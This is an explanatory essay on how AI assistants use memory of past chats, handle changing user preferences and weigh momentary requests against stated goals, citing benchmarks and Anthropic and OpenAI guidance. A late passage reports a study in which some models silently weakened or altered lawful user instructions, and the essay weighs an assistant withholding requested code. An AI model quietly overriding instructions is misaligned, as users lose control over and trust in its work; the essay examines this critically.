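Using notes instead of the full history made GPT-5.5 slightly less restrained and Gemini considerably more restrained. Gemini revealed private information in about 37% of the answers on sensitive events when it had the full history, and in under 7% when it had notes. When the researchers swapped the two models' notes, GPT-5.5 did worse with Gemini's notes than with its own, while Gemini did better with GPT-5.5's. A developer therefore can't judge a memory system without considering the model that reads it.

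Two more tasks tested whether the assistant would stop returning to a taste that had already shaped several answers. Most models did this well in chat, scoring 81% to 98%, but less well when recommending social media posts, scoring 60% to 85%.

### A passing state or a lasting change

Even a note that was right in March may be wrong in June. Or the user may only have had an unusual week, in which case the assistant should leave the note alone. A simple rule for numerical preferences shows what the decision depends on. Suppose the assistant keeps a running estimate of how many words a user wants:

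new estimate = old estimate + *w* × (latest request − old estimate)

The weight *w* is the share of the surprise that the assistant believes. Let *d* be the typical amount by which the standing preference drifts between occasions, and *n* the typical amount by which a single request differs from it. If both vary randomly, the best weight in the long run is

*w* = (√(ρ² + 4ρ) − ρ) / 2, where ρ = *d*² / *n*²

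This is the steady state of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements. Some invented values show how it behaves:

| Typical drift between occasions | Requests vary by 50 words | Requests vary by 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 words | *w* = 18% | *w* = 5% |
| 50 words | *w* = 62% | *w* = 22% |

If the estimate is 500 words and the user asks for 150, giving that request a weight of 5% lowers the estimate only to 483, while a weight of 62% lowers it to 284. The same request may reflect a temporary state in one user and a changed preference in another, and the assistant needs each user's history to tell which.

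Like Koren's drift term for film ratings, the rule suits gradual change. It works badly for Ana unless the assistant keeps separate estimates for requests she makes in a hurry and those she makes while studying. If each new request has a weight of 5%, a Sunday request for 600 words raises a single estimate from 150 words to only 172, and her requests over the next few hurried mornings lower it again.

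Notes written in words rarely come with such weights, and they tend to stay in use after they stop being relevant. In *PersonaMem-v3*, some interests end with the occasion that prompted them, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car. GPT-5.5 relied on the expired interest in about 26% of its answers when it used its own running profile, and in 51% when it used Mem0. Mem0 stores short dated facts and retrieves those most similar to the question, so a travel question can bring up a fact about a cruise that is already over. Coding agents that searched the history fell in between, at 37% to 40%.

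### Changes that nobody announces

The update rule also fails when a preference jumps, as it may after a new job or a diagnosis. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Over 13 weeks, 160 people described things they planned to do. For each event, they rated six of their own preferences that it might affect, once before it and again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

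That is the best available estimate, but it doesn't separate lasting change from a passing mood at either survey. Doing so would require a third rating some weeks later. More than four in five events fell short of the threshold, even though participants had picked preferences they thought the event might change. An assistant that revised its notes after every piece of news would therefore usually be wrong.

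The benchmark uses 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. One user likes to discuss philosophy through Socratic questions. She then becomes a chief executive and wants direct frameworks instead, but never tells the assistant that her preference has changed. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. The model picks from five answers, one of which would have suited her before the promotion.

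The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which was possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history. All 25 chose the outdated answer more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers, on average in 29% of errors instead of 25%. They were also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Both effects are consistent but small. Most of the difficulty in this benchmark comes from finding any preference at all in a very long history.

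In a smaller test to isolate the failure to update, Li and colleagues asked two newer models 200 questions about changed preferences, giving them only the relevant conversations, including the one about the life event. GPT-6 Astra got 27% right and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history. With one added sentence in which the user stated the change, accuracy rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. People could usually work out the new preference without that sentence. Given the old preference and the conversation about the event, at least two of three annotators picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases.

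Memory systems didn't help. A conventional keyword search found the conversation about the event in 18.5% of cases, slightly less often than random selection would have, because someone who talks about a promotion doesn't mention how she likes to discuss philosophy. When the two newer models wrote notes on the relevant conversations, with instructions to record changed preferences, and then answered from the notes, their accuracy fell to 21.5% and 42%.

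Models can also mishandle a change that the user announces. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied revisions within a single conversation. For example, a user asks for a calculation for four bags, suggests changing the number to two, and then either confirms the change or drops it. Eight models solved 55.4% of such tasks when the user revealed the details gradually and proposed no change, 49.9% when the user made a change, and 47.4% when the user considered a change but decided against it, leaving the task as it was. The wrong answers often contained the rejected number, so the models seem to have treated a number the user had only mentioned as one the user wanted. An assistant that made the same mistake in its notes would store wishes that the user had explicitly given up.

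### Asking before acting

If an assistant can't tell whether a preference still holds, it doesn't have to choose between the old note and a new guess. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied what people would like it to do instead. In their example, a user says they prefer savoury food, later mentions exploring local bakeries, and later still says they have come to enjoy something sweet. The preference is first *established*, then *uncertain*, then *revised*. Annotators working in five languages read 500 dialogues of these three kinds and picked the reply they preferred:

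| What the assistant does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the stored preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options without committing to one | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Switches to the new preference | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Annotators wanted the assistant to simply use a settled preference. When the preference was in doubt, 82% preferred a reply that asked, checked or offered options. Even after the user had given evidence of a new taste, annotators chose a reply that just switched to it only about a quarter of the time, and chose the more tentative replies about two-thirds of the time. The annotators were judging someone else's conversation, though, and might have less patience with questions in their own.

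Dey and colleagues then had eight models write replies to simulated users, and counted how often a reply's main strategy was one that people found acceptable. The models succeeded 83% of the time when the preference was established, 37% when it was uncertain and 48% when it was revised. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached 62% when it was uncertain and 68% when it was revised. The usual mistake was to act on the old preference, which was the main strategy in 59% of replies when the preference was uncertain. Many of those replies also contained a question or an alternative, so the models were not always as blunt as one would conclude from the main strategy alone.

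The models did better at recognizing a good reply than at writing one. Under uncertainty, they chose correctly 82% of the time from four replies, two of them acceptable, but wrote a good reply 37% of the time. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because guessing would give 50% on the choice task. If the models guessed whenever they didn't recognize an acceptable reply, they recognized one in about 65% of cases. The same correction gives about 67% for revised preferences and about 81% for established ones. The corrected scores are still clearly higher than the writing scores for uncertain and revised preferences, but not for established ones.

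When told which strategy to use, the models followed it in 95% of replies. General instructions about when to use each strategy didn't work reliably. They mostly made the models more cautious everywhere, which worsened replies about established preferences. In four smaller models, the researchers could tell about 80% of the time from internal activations whether a preference was established, uncertain or revised, but this information seemed to have little influence on the choice of strategy. Training worked better than general instructions. Rewarding the models when their internal representation of the strategy matched what people preferred in that state raised the share of acceptable replies from 48% to 65.5%, compared with 55.5% for ordinary training on the same data.

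### What memory saves

If the assistant forgot everything to prevent these errors, Ana would have to ask for brevity nine times to avoid one misplaced short answer. A note that she wants about 150 words between meetings would prevent both the repeated requests and the misplaced answer.

Some measurements support the case for memory. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether an agent learns how its user likes it to act. Without memory, the agent chose correctly in 40.3% of the final tests. When it kept notes in a file, accuracy varied widely, from above 90% for one combination of user and model to below 20% for another. In *PersonaMem-v3*, GPT-5.5's score for personalized chat replies rose from 47% with the user's full history to 58% with its own notes, and Gemini's rose from 45% to 53%. The notes also reduced what GPT-5.5 had to read for each request from about 417,000 tokens, or fragments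 of words, to about 5,300. But they left out detail, and GPT-5.5 could find a half-remembered post in only 6% of cases with notes, compared with 49% with the full history.

Written notes also have the advantage that users can read, correct and delete them, as Jiang and colleagues point out. Cahyono recommends that assistants show users their notes and record where each one came from. If Ana could see that "prefers short answers" came from a message at 8:50 on a Tuesday, she could limit it to mornings herself. She could also state the limit in her standing instructions to ChatGPT. But deleting a note may not be enough, because ChatGPT can also draw on past chats and might reach the same conclusion again from the original conversation.

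## Which wish should prevail when they conflict

Emil, another invented user, is teaching himself to program. In September he told his assistant that he wanted to learn to code properly. At 2 a.m. one night in November, after two hours stuck on an exercise, he asks for the finished solution. Nobody marks the exercise, so he isn't cheating. Even if the assistant correctly works out that his wish to learn is a standing preference and his wish for the solution is a momentary one, it still has to decide what to send him.

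Ana's wishes don't conflict like this. On Sunday she doesn't regret the two-line answer she got on Tuesday, and an assistant that knows her situation can satisfy her on both days. Emil's two wishes concern the same answer, so knowing more about his situation may not be enough to satisfy both. But his wishes might not conflict either. He can want to learn to code without wanting to learn every part of it, and he may have decided that this exercise on date formats isn't worth another hour.

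### The case for the request

Emil is entitled to decide how to spend his night, and the request is the latest thing he has said about it. He may also have reasons he hasn't typed, such as a headache or an early train. The assistant's notes about him are older and may be wrong. Li and colleagues found that models often miss a changed preference even when they have the relevant conversations. An assistant that overruled requests because of its notes could easily enforce a wish the user had already given up.

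Developers have a further reason to follow requests, because each of their decisions affects a great many people. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) argues, on grounds of human autonomy and intellectual freedom, that if the company trained its models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. A friend who refuses to give Emil the solution makes a judgement about one person, but a developer that trains a model to refuse makes that judgement about every tired student who asks.

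### The case for the standing preference

People sometimes regret within hours what they asked for when tired or upset. The economist George Loewenstein described a *hot-cold empathy gap*. People in a "hot" state, such as hunger, pain or anger, underestimate how differently they will feel when it passes, and people in a "cold" state underestimate how strongly a hot one will affect them.

Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen tested this in 1998 by asking office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later, either in the late afternoon, when they would probably be hungry, or just after lunch. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack:

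| | To receive when hungry | To receive after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Not hungry when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The workers sensibly took into account how hungry they would be the following week. But being hungry when they chose also raised the share by 22 and 16 percentage points, although that hunger would have passed by then.

Emil may be making the same mistake if he thinks at 2 a.m. that he won't care tomorrow how he finished the exercise. He has wanted to learn for months, mostly while rested, and he will be rested again when he lives with the result. This is the best argument for giving his standing preference priority.

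However, the empathy gap also affects people when they are rested. In September, a rested Emil may have underestimated how miserable it is to stare at the same error message for two hours. The snack experiment shows that people's current state distorts their forecasts, but it doesn't show which snack they should have had. Applying the result to tiredness and frustration is plausible, but it is an extrapolation.

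### A user with two sides

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this kind of inner conflict mathematically in users of online platforms. It starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

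In the model, a user looks at a series of items, such as videos, and has two sides, which the researchers call system 1 and system 2. System 1 is impulsive. After each item, it is drawn in with probability *p*, and the user then moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, system 2, the reflective side, decides whether to continue. After each item, there is a probability *q* that system 2 still benefits from continuing. Once it stops benefiting, all further items are worth nothing to it. System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform at all, taking into account that system 1 may prolong the visit.

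Let *v* be the average value of an item while system 2 is still interested, and *W* the value of spending the same time elsewhere. These assumptions imply that

average length of a visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average value of a visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The term *p*/(1 − *p*) is the number of items the user looks at after they have stopped being worthwhile. With invented values of *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the results are:

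| Platform | *p* | *q* | Items per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | .80 | 5 | +5 |
| Harder to put down | .50 | .80 | 6 | +4 |
| Much harder to put down | .80 | .80 | 9 | +1 |
| Harder still | .90 | .80 | 14 | −4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | .89 | 9 | +9 |

As the platform becomes harder to stop using, visits get longer and less valuable. At *p* = .90 a visit would do more harm than good, so system 2 decides against visiting and engagement suddenly drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

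A visit of nine items can be worth either 1 or 9 to the user, so a designer who sees only its length can't tell which change has happened. Even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare has this problem. In the model, a user's decision to come back is better evidence than time spent, because the deliberate system 2 makes it. But real people also open apps out of habit, so return visits are an imperfect guide. The researchers recommend learning which content is like chips and which is like salad, and argue that even a little extra data can help.

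Experiments on real platforms support the idea that what people do online can differ from what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some were happier. In 2022, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song reported a randomized experiment in which people could limit their own future screen time. This option substantially reduced their use, which is hard to explain if they were already using their phones only as much as they wanted. The researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, though that figure depends on their economic model. In a later audit of Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by engagement amplified hostile political content, and that users did not prefer the political posts it selected.

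These results show that behaviour can be a poor guide to what people want, but they don't show that reflective preferences should always prevail over impulsive ones. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that they should when they treat the preferences of the reflective system 2 as the person's actual ones. They also warn against assuming that everything that appeals to the impulsive system 1 is harmful.

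For an assistant, the time a user spends can mislead in the opposite direction. Emil could get the finished solution in a minute, while learning to write it might take 40. A developer who treated short conversations and satisfied replies as signs of success would conclude that Emil wants solutions, much as the host concluded that the guest wanted more chips.

### Letting the person decide

Emil could settle the matter in advance by telling the assistant, "After midnight, give me only hints, even if I ask for the solution." The assistant would then have an instruction for this situation and wouldn't need to infer one from his general wish to learn. The screen-time experiment suggests that some people would use such an option.

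But at 2 a.m. Emil may write, "Forget what I said about hints." If the assistant complies, his earlier instruction was only a reminder. If it refuses, it puts his earlier wish above his current one. As a compromise, Emil could specify in advance that he can cancel the rule only after a ten-minute wait. This would give him time to calm down and still leave the decision to him.

The assistant could also ask Emil now whether he wants the full solution or a hint about the line that fails. When a stored preference was in doubt, most of Dey and colleagues' annotators preferred this sort of tentative reply. But Emil will be just as tired when he answers as he was when he made the request. People also often construct preferences as they answer, so the wording may influence the result. Emil might answer "Shall I finish this so you can sleep?" differently from "Would you rather work this one out yourself?"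 Still, a question can remind him of a goal he lost sight of while frustrated.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI prescribe

In the terms of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Emil's immediate desire is working code, his final goal may be to learn to write it himself, and his background desiderata presumably include getting the code in the language he is learning. Anthropic also asks Claude to respect users' autonomy and pay attention to their wellbeing. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way. Claude should also consider the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and accept only the kinds of reliance the user would endorse on reflection.

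In an example from Anthropic that is close to Emil's case, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their abilities. Emil has said so, which gives Claude a reason to mention his goal, but respecting his autonomy means leaving the decision to him. Claude would therefore probably offer a hint and write the solution if he still wanted it.

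In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes faithfulness to human intent one of five core values, and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that this doesn't mean models should follow instructions word for word. A new subsection explains how models should use past conversations and memories to understand a user's intentions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

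In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the limits on inferring what a user wants. The model should use a person's history to adapt its answers, but should not overgeneralize from it or let it override the details of a request. If the model expects the user might not endorse the request on reflection, it should check. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility and help the user think it over, but must not treat its prediction of the user's decision as one the user has already made.

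OpenAI's models should therefore also give Emil the solution if he still wants it after a reminder or question. The two companies' approaches differ more when the assistant can't ask. Suppose Emil requests the solution and goes to bed, expecting to find it in the morning. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should finish the code, because a guess that he would rather learn can't replace his instruction. Anthropic wants Claude to consider what he would endorse on reflection, which leaves it slightly more room to stop at a detailed hint, as long as it tells him that it stopped there. But the difference is small, because Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what users "really" want.

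Human agency, another of OpenAI's five values, doesn't settle Emil's case. Newsroom America describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Giving Emil the solution would respect his choice, but a hint would do more to improve his understanding. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases. The angry email arguably has this weakness, since hardly anyone would object to pausing briefly before sending it.

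### Stakes, reversibility and the cost of asking

Suppose the assistant estimates the chance that the user will later regret getting what they asked for. If it follows the request, the expected cost is that chance multiplied by the harm done if the user does regret it. If it holds back, the expected cost is the chance that the user would *not* have regretted it, multiplied by the harm of withholding it. Asking has its own cost in time and annoyance. With invented numbers:

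| Request | Chance of regret | Harm if followed and regretted | Harm if wrongly withheld | Expected cost of following | Expected cost of holding back | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution, when the user has never mentioned learning | 20% | 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Solution, for Emil | 50% | 2 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Send an angry email | 30% | 20 | 1 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
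| Repair a shop's website that has crashed | 5% | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 19.0 | 2.0 |

The assistant should ask Emil first, but give the solution straight away to a user who has never mentioned learning. It should repair the website immediately, even if its owner is also learning to code, because the owner loses sales with every minute of discussion. For the email, asking gives the smallest loss, assuming the user answers as they would after reflection. If an angry user corrects only half of the mistakes when asked, the loss is 0.5 + 3.0 = 3.5, which is worse than leaving the email unsent until morning. The assistant therefore has good reason to suggest saving the email as a draft, and people who know their own tempers have good reason to set up a delay in advance.

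Asking is also a small burden only if the assistant does it rarely. *Forethought's Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes that an AI should be a thoughtful advisor rather than a decision-maker, and often ask clarifying questions before giving advice. It adds that developers have to balance this against the risk of the AI being annoying or pushing an agenda. A question about every exercise would soon annoy Emil, and he would probably start approving everything without thinking.

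One finished solution does little lasting harm, because Emil can study it tomorrow or try a similar exercise. If he asks for one every night until spring, he may never learn to program, although no single answer would have caused this. An assistant that considers each request separately will miss the problem. One with memory could raise it on a Saturday afternoon, when Emil is rested and isn't waiting for anything. By then, the repeated requests would also be evidence that he no longer cares much about learning, so the assistant should ask whhe​ther he still wants to learn rather than remind him that he does.

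### The charge of paternalism

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that people who claim to know someone's "real" self can use that claim to justify ignoring what the person says. They can then describe coercion as freedom, since the real self supposedly wanted it. An assistant that withheld the solution because Emil "really" wants to learn would be using this argument, and he couldn't refute it, because the assistant could treat any protest as a sign of tiredness.

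A model can substitute its own judgement for the user's without the user noticing. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business tasks, such as drafting negotiated payment terms, and counted how often they weakened or altered an instruction without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models. This conflicts with Anthropic's guidance that Claude should voice its disagreement and then respect the user's wishes. The tasks did not set a user's momentary wish against a lasting one, so the figures don't show how often Claude would overrule Emil.

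Defenders of standing preferences can reply that the assistant affects Emil's learning whatever it does, and that ignoring a goal he has stated is hardly more respectful than mentioning it. The objection applies to an assistant that secretly changes the answer or won't accept a refusal, but it is much weaker against one that says, "You told me you wanted to learn this. Do you still want the full solution?" and then accepts his answer.

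This reply is sound, but it doesn't make the assistant neutral, because someone still has to choose which goal to mention. Suppose Emil also said in October that he wanted more sleep. This is a standing preference too, and the quickest way to satisfy it is to give him the solution. If the assistant reminds him only about learning, it favours one of his lasting wishes over another. It could mention both in one sentence, or give him the code and offer to go through it with him the next day.
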